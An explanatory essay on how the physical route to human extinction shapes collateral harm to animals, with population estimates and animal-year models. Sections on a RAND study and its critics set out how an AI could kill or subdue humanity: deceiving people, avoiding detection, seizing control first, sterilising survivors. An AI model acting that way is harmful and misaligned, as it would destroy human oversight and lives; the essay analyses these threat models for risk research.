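# How the route to human extinction determines collateral harm to animals

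## The question and the four routes

Collateral harm to animals is the unintended harm that a catastrophe fatal to humanity does to other animals. Its size depends on the route, meaning the physical way in which all humans die. Some routes would leave most animals unharmed, while others would kill a great many, in some cases well before the last human dies.

Suppose a disease kills every human but infects no other species. The forests, oceans and climate would remain, and the only change for wild deer would be the absence of hunters and traffic. Now suppose the climate heats until nowhere on Earth can support people. Humans would survive for a long time because they have buildings, stored food and machines, and can move. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, writes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) that people facing a changed climate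 would look for new places to live, even at the poles. Deer, elephants and lions are much less able to adapt in these ways, so humans would probably be among the last large animals to die. All humans die in both cases, so a count of human deaths doesn't show the difference in harm to animals.

### The four routes

Nuclear winter is years of darkness and cold caused by soot that burning cities send into the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above the weather. Soot can stay there for years, but it lasts only days or weeks lower down, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered. The severity of the winter depends largely on the soot load, the mass of soot that reaches the stratosphere. Researchers give this in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes.

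A pathogen that infects many species kills humans and other animals with the same disease. The extent of the epizootic, an epidemic among animals, depends on the pathogen's host range, the set of species it can infect. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, could have the broadest host range because many immune systems and microbial predators might fail to recognise them. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reports in *Extinction of the human species* that a group of leading biologists called in 2024 for a halt to work towards creating them.

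Deliberate ecosystem disruption kills humans by wrecking the climate, food sources or habitats that they and other animals depend on. A person or AI system chooses the disruption, but may not be targeting either people or animals. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions the possibility of an AI that modifies the Earth's environment on a large scale and is indifferent to whether humans survive.

Quiet targeted extinction kills or sterilises only humans and does not directly affect other species or the climate. It would still affect livestock and pets indirectly, because they depend on people. Sterilisation is also slow. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that humans who can no longer reproduce are not yet extinct, and the youngest of them could live for most of a century.

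These definitions leave out who or what starts the catastrophe, although writers on AI risk often sort their scenarios that way. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch, 2025) classifies scenarios by whether anybody intended the killing and, if so, whether it was states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. That is sensible for preventing extinction, but a nuclear winter would harm animals equally whether a general or an AI launched the missiles. Who or what caused the extinction matters to animals mainly afterwards, because an AI system that outlives humanity might use the land, sunlight and materials that animals need.

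The routes can also combine. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that pathogens, for example, may be most plausible as a cause of extinction alongside other factors, so an actual extinction might not fit neatly into one route.

### Human extinction, animal extinction and loss of control

Sienicki and Sienicki define human extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. The extinction of all animals would be a far larger event, and a catastrophe could kill every human without coming close to killing every fish.

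Critch also includes scenarios in which a few humans survive. A few thousand survivors would hardly matter to wild animals in the year of the catastrophe, but they might matter a lot over centuries. Vermeer's team at RAND estimates that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, which would presumably bring back hunting and farming.

Loss of control need not kill anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki describe permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over civilisation's direction and has no realistic way to regain it, though people may survive and even prosper. They also list a civilisational collapse that humans survive but never recover from. For animals, disempowerment might look more like the present than like extinction, because slaughterhouses could keep running if prosperous people still want meat.

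The popular term "existential risk" covers all of these outcomes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as a risk that threatens either to end intelligent life from Earth early or to ruin its prospects for good. Published probabilities often combine these outcomes too. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to advanced AI causing human extinction "or an equivalently bad outcome". The philosopher Toby Ord's well-known estimate of one in six for the coming century is also for existential catastrophe, not extinction alone. Multiplying such figures by an estimate of animal deaths gives the wrong answer, because an unknown share of the probability is for outcomes in which people, and possibly their farms, survive.

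### How the question arose

The question came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and in particular out of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be a priority. Many longtermists have worked on preventing human extinction. In 2018 Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz defended that work in the essay *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. Harling (2020), in *X-risks to all life v. to humans*, argued that a catastrophe's effect on other life matters too, because it changes the odds that intelligent life evolves again. That makes animals important as possible ancestors of a new civilisation, which is separate from concern about whether they suffer or die.

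In 2022, a team of five with little initial background in the subject examined the 2018 claim as a red-team exercise, meaning they committed to attacking it before doing most of the research. They argued that the value of preventing human extinction depends on how humans would go extinct. Suppose most wild animals have lives so full of hunger, disease and early death that they would be better off not existing, and that this will continue. Someone who holds this view might consider a catastrophe that ends all life on Earth an improvement, because it would also end that suffering. A catastrophe that kills only humans would leave the suffering in place and remove the one species that might have reduced it. In another case, an AI replaces humanity and takes so much of the sun's energy that animals die out too. The value of that outcome depends largely on whether the AI has experiences and what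 they are like.

The argument depends almost entirely on the premise about wild animals' lives, and the team conceded that the evidence for it is insufficient. But the route matters even to someone who rejects the premise. If wild lives are mostly good, the ranking reverses, so the end of all life becomes the worst case and a humans-only extinction the milder one. Although the exercise suggested otherwise, the team member who wrote the section on routes concluded that reducing extinction risk is probably good, because a small chance of an extremely good future outweighs the other considerations.

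Another member used the differences between routes to draw conclusions about priorities, and estimated a 52.5% chance that preventing "all or nothing" events such as a large asteroid impact is bad, while working against misaligned AI and, less certainly, pathogens is good. That number deserves little trust because it is the product of two personal guesses, multiplied as if they were independent. It does show how much the conclusion can depend on the route.

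In *Animals and Longtermism*, Horta and Rozas (2024) argue from longtermism's own premises that people who care about the far future should count animals. A longtermist has to accept that people can influence the long-term future and that what happens then is very important. Neither premise is limited to humans, so excluding animals requires another premise, such as that their interests count for nothing. Horta and Rozas reply that ethicists have long accepted sentience, the capacity for good or bad experiences, as sufficient for moral consideration, and that even a person who gives an animal's interests less weight than a human's still has to give them some.

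Horta and Rozas argue against the view that the far future will go much the same for animals whatever people do, pointing to the scale of what people already do. By the estimates they cite, humans kill over 80 billion land vertebrates and two trillion aquatic vertebrates a year for their own use, and new techniques could raise the numbers and worsen the treatment. They also think a warmer Earth would probably hold more land animals, mostly of kinds that produce many young that die early, even as the number of species falls. They say people tend to miss this because they confuse the number of species with the number of individuals.

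Horta and Rozas consider it self-defeating to leave these problems to future technical or moral progress, because that kind of moral progress depends on people first promoting concern for animals.

The argument for including animals is hard to fault, but it concerns futures in which humans stay around, and Horta and Rozas don't compare ways of going extinct. The reasoning still applies to extinction, because the animals alive after the last human dies would be as sentient as they were before. The harms would change, however, since the slaughterhouses would stop and there would be no prospect of people vaccinating or rescuing wild animals.

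The most direct statement of the gap is *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* (2025), an essay by a writer who signs as Jo on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Jo went looking for earlier work on what happens to animals after a human catastrophe. In every example Jo found, one of the following was true:

- The writer conflated risks to humans with risks to all sentient life.
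- The writer expected digital minds to matter more than animals on Earth.
- The writer was mostly interested in astronomical outcomes such as the settlement of space.
- The writer assumed that AI would turn out well for humans and animals together, or badly for both.

Jo thinks the larger considerations are important and probably outweigh those limited to Earth. Conflating human extinction with the end of all sentient life makes it impossible to compare the routes by their harm to animals, because every route then has the same animal toll.

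Jo then lists the catastrophes most likely to leave wild animals alive on a planet that no one controls: pathogens, nuclear war, an extreme collapse from lack of energy, and an AI that kills or disempowers humans but can't keep itself going. Jo does not estimate how many animals each of these would kill, and sets aside the case in which an AI takes over the planet. In *Poll*, Jo (2025) asked forum readers whether the next existential catastrophe would more likely than not end all animal sentience, and their answers ranged from very unlikely to quite probable.

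The claim that this question is neglected rests on one careful reader's impression, not a systematic review. Jo's essay is, by its own description, an unpolished draft with about thirty references, many of them from the same community. Jo noticed only after publishing it that a 2023 forum post had already modelled AI doom and wild animals with four variables. Jo also concedes that the topic is speculative and that people can do next to nothing about a future without humans in charge. That understates what people can do, because they can still choose which catastrophes to work on preventing first, and the toll on animals might affect that choice.

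Work on the routes themselves has the opposite gap, in that it considers only human deaths. Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, but Scientific American reports their conclusions only on whether an AI could use each to kill every human. ÓhÉigeartaigh likewise restricts the 2025 review to "what could kill everyone, and how likely is it to happen?", where "everyone" means people. Longtermists may now be paying even less attention to the subject. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, has the impression that they have turned from events that would kill all humans towards AI risks that would not.

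### What evidence there is

Climate models of nuclear winter estimate how soot would change temperature and sunlight, but the evidence on how those changes would affect animals is weak. The National Academies count ecosystem effects, along with fires and their emissions, among the most uncertain links between nuclear war and its effects, and their review leaves out radioactive fallout. The evidence on a pathogen that infects many species comes from past epizootics, none of which came close to killing across most of the animal kingdom. Mirror bacteria do not exist, so there are no outbreaks to study. The main evidence on ecosystem disruption is the fossil record of mass extinctions, some of which took thousands of years. It shows what share of species was lost, but not how many animals died. The evidence on a quiet extinction comes from places people have left, all of them small and in a world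 that is still populated.

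## Deciding what counts as harm to animals

An estimate of how each route would affect animals has to start with the number of animals alive. The figures for farmed chickens are fairly good, but those for wild fish differ by a factor of almost 300.

### How many animals are alive

The most detailed count of wild mammals is in *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023). According to Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals*, the team had population data for only 392 land species, about 6% of the total, and estimated the rest with a machine learning model. The count included almost 56 billion bats and 25 billion rodents. Live Science puts all mammals other than humans at around 130 billion. Santini and colleagues disputed the method. Using local population densities, they got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species,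 while the original team had 22 million for all wild land mammals. In *Reply to Santini et al* (2024), the original team answers that ten species make up about 85% of that weight and that the alternative method gives implausibly high populations.

*Global abundance estimates for 9,700 bird species* (Callaghan, Nakagawa and Cornwell, 2021) combined expert counts of 724 species with birdwatchers' records of the rest. Its median estimate is 50 billion birds, but its mean is 428 billion because each species' estimate has a long upper tail, and a few enormous values pull the mean up. The paper also sorted each species' simulated values before adding them, lowest with lowest and highest with highest, as if an overcount of one species meant an overcount of every other. *Difficulties in summing log-normal distributions for abundance and potential solutions* (Talis, Che-Castaldo and Lynch, 2023) showed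 that this greatly exaggerates the uncertainty. Two other methods tested in that paper also gave totals close to 50 billion, with far less spread. This makes 50 billion the better summary of the species estimates, but those estimates may still be wrong. An older study put the total at 200 to 400 billion.

Estimates of the number of wild fish are mostly guesswork. Reducing Suffering's web page *How many wild animals are there* gives 10 trillion to 1 quadrillion or more, but describes its figures as amateur estimates. Live Science gives 3.5 trillion, which looks too low. People catch between 790 billion and 2.3 trillion wild fish a year, according to Rethink Priorities' *Estimates of global captive vertebrate numbers*. If only 3.5 trillion were alive, the yearly catch would equal between a fifth and two-thirds of all the fish in the world, including deep-sea species that are hardly fished.

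Arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders, mites and crustaceans, far outnumber all of these. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg et al., 2023) uses measurements from about 500 sites to estimate that there are 10 quintillion (10¹⁹) soil arthropods, within a factor of two. About 95% are mites and springtails, tiny soil animals that aren't insects. Arthropods that live above ground add little to the total, so the 10 quintillion insects that Live Science reports is probably at least ten times too high. The soil estimate is also biased, because researchers sampled mostly in rich countries and in seasons when arthropods are plentiful. Nematodes, which are mostly microscopic worms, may be ten to a thousand times as numerous as arthropods.

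Farmed animals are easier to count, as long as the number alive at any one time is not confused with the number killed each year. Anthis and Anthis (2019) estimate in *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates* that 31 billion land animals are on farms at any one time. About 24 billion of them are chickens, and this is the number of chickens a sudden catastrophe would affect. Farmers slaughter nearly 69 billion chickens a year because most live only for weeks.

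Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* uses 2015 data to estimate that 73 to 180 billion farmed fish are alive at once. Rethink Priorities prefers a more detailed estimate of 85 billion for 2016 because it accounts for differences in slaughter age between countries. From that estimate, Rethink Priorities projects 103 billion for 2020. Another of its estimates puts farmed shrimp at 230 billion, so they may outnumber farmed fish.

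| Group | Alive at one time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wild mammals | 80 to 130 billion | Direct data for 6% of land species |
| Wild birds | About 50 billion, possibly 400 billion | Very wide ranges for many species |
| Wild fish | 3.5 trillion to 1 quadrillion or more | No systematic count |
| Soil arthropods | 5 to 20 quintillion | Few sites, biased towards rich countries |
| Farmed land animals | 31 billion | Dated, but fairly reliable |
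| Farmed fish | 73 to 180 billion | Inferred from tonnage, and out of date |

### Deaths, suffering and species

The simplest measure of harm is the number of deaths, but almost all the animals counted would be mites and springtails. A catastrophe that killed half of all soil arthropods would cause 5 quintillion deaths. Killing every wild fish as well would add 0.02%, even if there are a quadrillion of them, and killing every bird and mammal would add even less.

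Most of those arthropods would have died soon anyway. A female dust mite lives for at most 70 days, according to Reducing Suffering. If soil arthropods lived that long on average, about 50 quintillion would die in an ordinary year, ten times as many as in the catastrophe. Some soil mites live longer and many young ones die sooner, so this is only an illustration.

Someone who only counted deaths would also eventually have to call a catastrophe an improvement if it kept animal populations small. Every animal dies exactly once, so a catastrophe can only change when animals die and how many are born afterwards. If a population stays at half its old size for decades, fewer animals will die over those decades than if nothing had happened.

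Suffering while dying is closer to what most people care about. It should be measured as the difference in suffering between the death an animal gets and the one it would otherwise have had. A sparrow that starves in a nuclear winter might have starved in an ordinary winter a year later. A farmed pig would otherwise have been slaughtered, which is usually much quicker than starving in a locked shed. Nobody has a unit of suffering that works for both a pig and a springtail, and it isn't known whether springtails feel anything. In practice, an estimate can give how many animals die in a certain way and roughly how long they take to die.

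Species loss, the percentage of species that die out, can be very different from the percentage of animals that die. The median bird species in the data of Callaghan and colleagues has about 450,000 members. If 99% of them died, about 4,500 would be left. A species can still exist at that size, since 12% of the species in the data already have fewer than 5,000 members, although one that rare is easy to wipe out. If only the 1,180 species with fewer than 5,000 members died out, the world would lose 12% of the bird species in the data but fewer than 6 million birds, about 0.01% of the total.

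Wild mammals have declined far more than a count of extinct species would suggest. They weighed about 200 million tonnes in total in the 1850s, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), and weigh 60 million today, according to the Weizmann Institute, where much of that research took place. Yet in *Circling the drain*, Dirzo, Ceballos and Ehrlich (2022) count fewer than 700 vertebrate species of all kinds that have gone extinct, or survive only in captivity, over about 500 years. They argue that people underestimate the present crisis because they look for extinctions and overlook collapsing populations. For the same reason, a projection of species loss after a nuclear war can't be used to measure how many animals would die.

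### Counting animal-years

Animal-years are the number of animals multiplied by the years they live, which puts a short die-off and a lasting change on the same scale. Suppose a population of N animals falls by a fraction f and then recovers, quickly at first and then more slowly. T is the time constant, the time it takes for the gap to shrink to about 37% of its original size. After t years the population is still short by N × f × e^(−t/T) animals. Adding up the shortfall over all future years gives:

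Loss ≈ N × f × T animal-years

If half the animals die and T is 10 years, the loss is N × 0.5 × 10, or 5N. For 50 billion birds, that is 250 billion bird-years. If the population instead falls by only 1% but never recovers, the loss over a million years is N × 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000N, which for birds is 500 trillion bird-years. That is 2,000 times the loss from the die-off, and the permanent 1% fall passes the die-off's total after 500 years.

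A more severe die-off makes little difference. The fraction f can't be more than 1, so with a ten-year recovery the loss can't exceed 10N. The duration of a change has no such limit, so lasting changes dominate any total that includes future animals.

A very slow recovery has much the same effect as a permanent fall. Dirzo and colleagues say that the variety of species takes millions of years to recover from a mass extinction. The number of animals might recover much sooner, as the surviving species multiply. T for a mass extinction could therefore be anything from decades to millions of years, and it is usually the most uncertain number in the formula.

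The change can also be a gain. If humans disappeared and wild mammals became as plentiful as they were in 1850, f would be negative for them. For farmed chickens, f would be close to 1, probably permanently. But the number of chicken-years lost depends on how long people would otherwise have kept farming chickens, which nobody can predict for the next century, let alone a million years. Recent farming levels don't provide a stable baseline either, since the number of farmed fish killed each year rose ninefold between 1990 and 2019, according to Fishcount.

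Adding different animals together also requires deciding how much each one counts. If a year of a mite's or springtail's life counted for a millionth of a year of a bird's, soil arthropods would still outweigh 50 billion birds by 200 to 1. It is safer to give the result for each group separately, so that the overall conclusion doesn't depend on a guess about mites.

### Animals alive today and animals in the future

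Someone who counts only the animals alive today reaches a different answer, because on this view an animal that never comes into existence has lost nothing. A catastrophe that kills half of all birds takes away whatever time those 25 billion birds had left, perhaps a few years each. A permanent 1% fall caused by slightly poorer breeding needn't harm any living bird, so it is hardly bad on this view, even though it looked 2,000 times worse than the catastrophe when future birds were counted.

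Philosophers call such views person-affecting, because on them an outcome can only be worse if it is worse for somebody. They fit the common intuition that killing an animal is much worse than failing to create one. Taken strictly, though, they also give no reason to avoid a change that would fill the next million years with animals in agony, since none of those animals exists yet. Many people who hold such a view make an exception for lives of suffering, so that future animals count if they would be miserable.

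A person who counts future animals in full can still doubt that any effect lasts a million years, because an ice age or another catastrophe might erase it, or ecosystems might return to their earlier state. If the chance of erasure is 1% each year, the "permanent" 1% fall lasts a century on average and removes only 1N animal-years, while the die-off with a ten-year recovery still removes about 4.5N. The 1% fall removes more only if the yearly chance of erasure is below about 0.2%. The extinction of a major group of animals would easily meet that condition because it can't be undone, but a shift in the number of insects is much less certain to meet it.

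### A model with four variables

The 2023 forum post that Jo found too late reduces the whole matter to four yes-or-no questions. "Doom" in the post is a single event that eliminates all humans, and the writer considers only what happens to wild animals afterwards. The questions are:

- If wild animals survive doom, are their lives good on balance?
- If doom doesn't happen, do humans make things better for wild animals than they would be without humans?
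- With that human influence included, are wild animals' lives good on balance?
- Does doom kill all wild animals, or does it leave their long-term numbers roughly as they were?

If whatever causes human extinction also kills animals, it harms those whose lives alongside humans would have been good and benefits those whose lives would have been bad. If the animals survive, losing humans harms those that humans would have helped and benefits those that humans would have harmed.

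Four of the 16 combinations of answers contradict themselves, since humans can't turn good lives into bad ones by improving them. Doom is good for wild animals in six of the remaining 12 and bad in the other six. This even split comes from the symmetry of the questions and isn't evidence that the odds are even. The writer gives no probabilities and asks readers for theirs.

The model is useful because it separates the value of wild lives from the effect humans have on them. Its weakest assumption is that doom kills every wild animal or none. A nuclear winter or an animal epidemic would probably kill many animals and leave many others alive. To allow for that, let W be the total value of wild animals' lives with humans around, and V the total without humans, where either can be negative. If doom permanently removes a share s of wild animal life, it changes the total by (1 − s) × V − W.

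Suppose wild lives are good and there would be somewhat more of them without humans, with W at 100 and V at 120. Doom is then worth +20 to wild animals if it spares them all and −100 if it kills them all. The sign changes when s is about 17%. If wild lives are bad, with W at −100 and V at −120, the signs are reversed but the turning point is the same. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a route that permanently removes a tenth of wild animal life could have the opposite sign from one that removes a quarter, a difference that a yes-or-no question would not capture.

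The post also mixes up how well animals live with how many of them there are. Its examples of harm by humans include deforestation and hunting, which reduce the number of wild animals. Someone who thinks that most wild lives are bad would see this reduction as a benefit. Whether humans help animals therefore depends partly on whether wild lives are good, although these are separate questions in the model.

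Leaving out farmed animals is reasonable if fish and insects count, because wild animals then far outnumber farmed ones. It's harder to justify if only land vertebrates count, since 31 billion farmed animals is substantial next to 50 billion wild birds.

The writer also sets aside the pain of dying, arguing that it is unclear whether death in a catastrophe hurts more than the death an animal would have had otherwise, and that any extra pain would be negligible compared with the long-run effects. The animal-years formula can be used to check the second claim. In the die-off with a ten-year recovery, 0.5N animals die and the population loses 5N animal-years, or ten for each death. The extra pain of each death would have to matter as much as ten years of ordinary life to equal the long-run effect. That is a lot, but it isn't absurd for an animal that starves over several weeks, especially if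 ordinary life is only slightly good or slightly bad.

If the same die-off also reduced animal numbers by 1% for a million years, about 20,000 animal-years would be lost for each death. The pain of dying would then be negligible unless an average year of wild life has almost no value, good or bad. So the claim holds for catastrophes that change animal numbers for a very long time, but it can fail when populations recover within decades. The model includes no such recoveries, because doom either wipes out all wild animals or leaves their long-term numbers unchanged. The claim also fails for anyone who counts only animals alive today.

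### Whether wild lives are worth living

The formula calculates how many animal-years would be lost, but it doesn't determine whether losing them would be bad. That depends on whether most wild animals would be better off not existing, which is the disputed premise of the 2022 red-team exercise.

The pessimistic case starts with the number of offspring. A female dust mite lays 60 to 100 eggs, and in a stable population all but about two of the offspring die before they reproduce. Many fish and insects lay far more eggs. The typical wild animal therefore hatches, lives for a few days and then starves or gets eaten. If dying takes hours and is very painful, a few days of life can hardly make up for it.

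Anyone who argues that wild animals' lives are bad overall has to show that the bad parts outweigh the good ones, and a high death rate alone doesn't show that. Much of an animal's life consists of getting what it wants, such as food, rest or a mate. Predators and starvation are easy to notice, but a deer that takes an hour to die painfully may have lived for years before that. Many of the offspring that die earliest are eggs or tiny larvae that may feel little or nothing, and if so, their deaths don't belong in the calculation.

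Part of the disagreement between pessimists and optimists is about whether to average over individuals or over time lived, and they can disagree about this while accepting the same facts. Suppose 100 mites hatch, 98 die after one day, and two reach adulthood and live for 70 days. A pessimist might focus on individuals, almost all of which have very short lives. An optimist might focus on time lived, most of which (140 of 238 mite-days) belongs to the two that reach adulthood.

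Even with better data on mites, people would still have to decide how bad an hour of dying is compared with a day of ordinary feeding. Some also think that no amount of mild contentment can make up for agony, and the data won't change their minds.

Animals' lives may be good on average in some species and bad in others. An elephant has few young and looks after them for years, so its life might be good even if the average springtail's is bad. In that case, a catastrophe that killed the large mammals and left small, fast-breeding animals to multiply would do harm both by ending good lives and by adding bad ones.

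Someone unsure whether wild animals' lives are good or bad can weight each possibility by its probability. If they think there is a 60% chance that these lives are good and a 40% chance that they are equally bad, each lost animal-year counts for a fifth of what it would if the lives were certainly good. At even odds, the possible good and bad in the lost years cancel out. The suffering of dying animals then matters more, because freezing to death is bad whether or not the life before it was worth living.

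People disagree less about farmed animals. Anthis and Anthis estimate that over 90% of them live in factory farms, and plenty of people who think a wild bird's life is good wouldn't say the same of a caged hen's. Both sides could regard the end of factory farming as a gain, even though the animals alive when the farmers died might suffer badly first.

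## How severe each route must be to kill every human

ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, leaving about 3 billion alive. A nuclear war would have to be far worse to kill everyone, so the effects of a war like this one on animals are a poor guide to the effects of one that causes human extinction.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose nuclear wars come in three grades:

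| Severity | Share of wars | Wild birds killed | Chance that all humans die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 1% | 0% |
| Severe | 9% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Extreme | 1% | 80% | 20% |

The average war in the table kills 3.5% of birds. But 96% of the wars that kill every human are extreme, so those wars kill about 77% of birds on average. Using the 3.5% figure for human extinction would understate bird deaths by a factor of 22.

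### The argument from human hardiness

This point came up in the replies to Harling, who had compared two disasters that each kill 99% of people. One is a pathogen that doesn't cross into other species, and the other is an asteroid 15 km across that also kills every land vertebrate heavier than 25 kg. Harling supposed a 1% chance of the pathogen in the next century and a 0.01% chance of the asteroid, which alone would make the pathogen 100 times as important. Because intelligent life might evolve again, Harling also guessed the chance that it wouldn't, at 70% after the pathogen and 95% after the asteroid. The chance of losing intelligent life for good is then 0.7% for the pathogen and 0.0095% for the asteroid, a ratio of about 74.

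One reader, whom Harling addresses as Carl (presumably Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk), objected that neither disaster would drive humanity extinct. The reader pointed out that 1% of humanity is 78 million people, more than lived in the Roman Empire, and that they would have modern farming knowledge and vast supplies. Crocodiles and our own ancestors survived the asteroid that ended the dinosaurs, and people today are far better equipped because they have food reserves and can produce food without sunlight. An asteroid bad enough to kill every human would also wipe out other species very thoroughly.

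Harling agreed that 99% was probably too low, but said that on biology alone people would have been unlikely to survive that asteroid, because large land animals didn't. Both views can be right, because human hardiness comes mostly from stored food, buildings and know-how, and it might not last. Ten years into a catastrophe, survivors whose stores have run out may be doing worse than rats, because humans are large, slow-breeding mammals.

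People are also hard to wipe out because they are numerous and widespread. Suppose humanity survives a disaster in 100 isolated groups, each with an independent 95% chance of dying out. The chance that all 100 die out is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A frog species that lives in only five places and faces the same odds in each has a 77% chance of extinction. Human extinction becomes more likely than not only when each group's chance of dying out passes 99.3%, at which point the frog's chance of extinction is about 97%. Real groups aren't independent, because the same dark sky would cover all of them, so this calculation overstates how safe people are. However, the frogs would face the same darkness without stored food.

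A targeted route, such as a pathogen that infects only humans, can become deadlier without harming other animals. Human resilience makes extinction less likely by any route, but it increases the harm to animals only when the same thing kills both humans and animals.

### Animals that would outlast people

People would probably outlast deer and elephants, but some animals are much harder to kill than people. The deep sea warms and cools slowly, so a few years of strange weather would barely affect its animals. But most of them eat scraps that sink from sunlit water, and a long enough darkness would starve them. Animals around hot vents on the seabed get their food from microbes that live on chemicals rather than sunlight.

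Burrowing protects an animal from fire and frost, but the animal still has to eat. Dormant animals can go without food for a while, and brine shrimp, for example, can survive for years as dried eggs. Very small animals need little food and breed fast, so a few survivors can repopulate a habitat. Many soil mites and springtails eat fungi and dead matter, and a mass die-off would supply plenty of both.

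No study has compared these animals with humans under the same catastrophe, so this is an inference from how the animals live. The fossil record gives it general support. ÓhÉigeartaigh counts five mass extinctions in the last 500 million years that each removed over 75% of species, and animals survived all of them. The worst was the Great Dying, about 252 million years ago. One respondent to Jo's forum poll points out that even this did not kill everything. The same respondent thinks there are too few nuclear weapons to end all animal sentience, and expects many intelligent animals to survive even an AI that kills humanity.

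The argument from hardiness works well for large land animals and species with small ranges, but poorly for soil arthropods, which far outnumber all mammals, birds and fish combined. A catastrophe could kill every human and almost every large mammal while the number of springtails hardly changed.

Which animals survive also matters for Harling's original question. If a disease killed all humans but spared other groups, Shulman thought, chimpanzees would be well placed to evolve human-like intelligence. After a disaster harsh enough to kill people through cold or heat, the survivors would probably be smaller and less closely related to us, so evolution would have further to go, though it might still have time. *Not all x-risk is the same*, another forum post, gives the Earth about 500 million years before a brighter sun makes it much less habitable, and Harling assumes 600 million. That is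 seven to nine times as long as the time since the dinosaurs died out. But as far as we know, human-level intelligence has evolved only once on Earth, so nobody can say whether it would evolve again in that time.

Harling's readers also worried that a new intelligent species might do things we would consider worthless, which would make its arrival less of a consolation. One reader built a quick model in which the prospect of such species cut Ord's one-in-six risk to between 9.8% and 12%, but warned against taking it seriously.

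### The RAND study

RAND's report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines how hard it would be to kill everyone. Vermeer and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out, and then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and counted only the death of every human as extinction.

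Vermeer writes in Scientific American that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or to irradiate all farmland. Burning the places with the most fuel would still produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

Pathogens were harder to judge. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, far more than the few thousand who might be enough to revive the species. To leave only 4,000, it would have to spare just one person in two million. The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, so an AI would need another way to reach them. Vermeer calls pathogens a plausible extinction threat. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out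 humanity* (2025) quotes more guarded passages from the report, in which the team could neither determine whether extinction was likely nor rule it out.

The third case was climate change. The team thinks people would survive ordinary warming from carbon dioxide. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and persist for hundreds or thousands of years, and enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. The report calls this a true extinction threat that could falsify the hypothesis, although the team couldn't see what role AI would have to play.

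This result is bad for animals, because the only case the team found clearly sufficient to kill everyone is an untargeted one, in which the whole planet becomes too hot for both people and large animals.

In the team's view, an AI would need four capabilities to succeed:

- It has the objective of causing human extinction.
- It can control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories.
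- It can persuade or deceive people into helping, and avoid detection for long enough.
- It can keep running without humans to maintain it.

Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but the team examined only three methods. They didn't test an AI that takes land and energy and kills people as a side effect. Such an AI could be fatal even without the first capability on the list.

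Critics of the study have also questioned why an AI would need to kill everyone in one campaign. Conquerors usually take control first, which requires far fewer deaths. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that gained control of humanity this way could then kill the remaining people by any method and at any pace.

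Rotterdam is a weak analogy, because the Dutch expected to live under occupation and might have fought on if they had expected extermination. The point about time is much better, since an isolated valley that can hold out against a pandemic for two years may not hold out against machines that search for a century. An AI with that much time could also choose a method that leaves animals alone, such as sterilising people, or it could let its factories slowly take over the land. An AI's control over the method therefore weakens the link between how hard humans are to kill and how much animals are harmed, but it doesn't guarantee that the harm is small.

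### How far other scholars agree

ÓhÉigeartaigh reaches a similar view from the wider literature and calls total human extinction "a very high bar", even for several threats combined. A catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, despite their ability to learn and respond.

Nuclear war appears unlikely to kill every human directly. Epidemics after European contact killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, but the survivors' descendants still live there. Among other species, disease contributed to only 3.7% of the known extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Scholars disagree more about engineered pathogens. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie consider extinction from them extremely unlikely, but Ord puts the risk at 1 in 30 this century.

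The review's evidence on environmental damage is the most useful for estimating harm to animals. Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza argue that civilisation would survive biodiversity loss unless it reached something like 90%, which they consider unlikely. Humans could presumably survive the end of civilisation, so killing everyone this way would require even more damage. Scholars disagree about whether an asteroid like the one that ended the dinosaurs would kill every human. If some people would survive it, even a disaster that removes three-quarters of species isn't always enough to cause human extinction.

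Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low, whereas Luke Kemp and colleagues call the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". These are all judgements about something that has never happened, and ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that there are no similar extinctions to learn from.

### Extinction in two stages

If a nuclear war alone would probably leave survivors, human extinction by that route requires either a much more extreme war or something that kills the survivors later. These two possibilities would affect animals very differently.

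An ordinary event could kill the survivors of an earlier catastrophe. RAND's report warns that a small remaining population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, even if it was large enough to recover. Suppose a war leaves 50,000 people alive, and droughts and local epidemics wipe out that population over three centuries. Animals would have suffered only a war too small to kill every human, and most animal populations would have had time to recover before the last human died.

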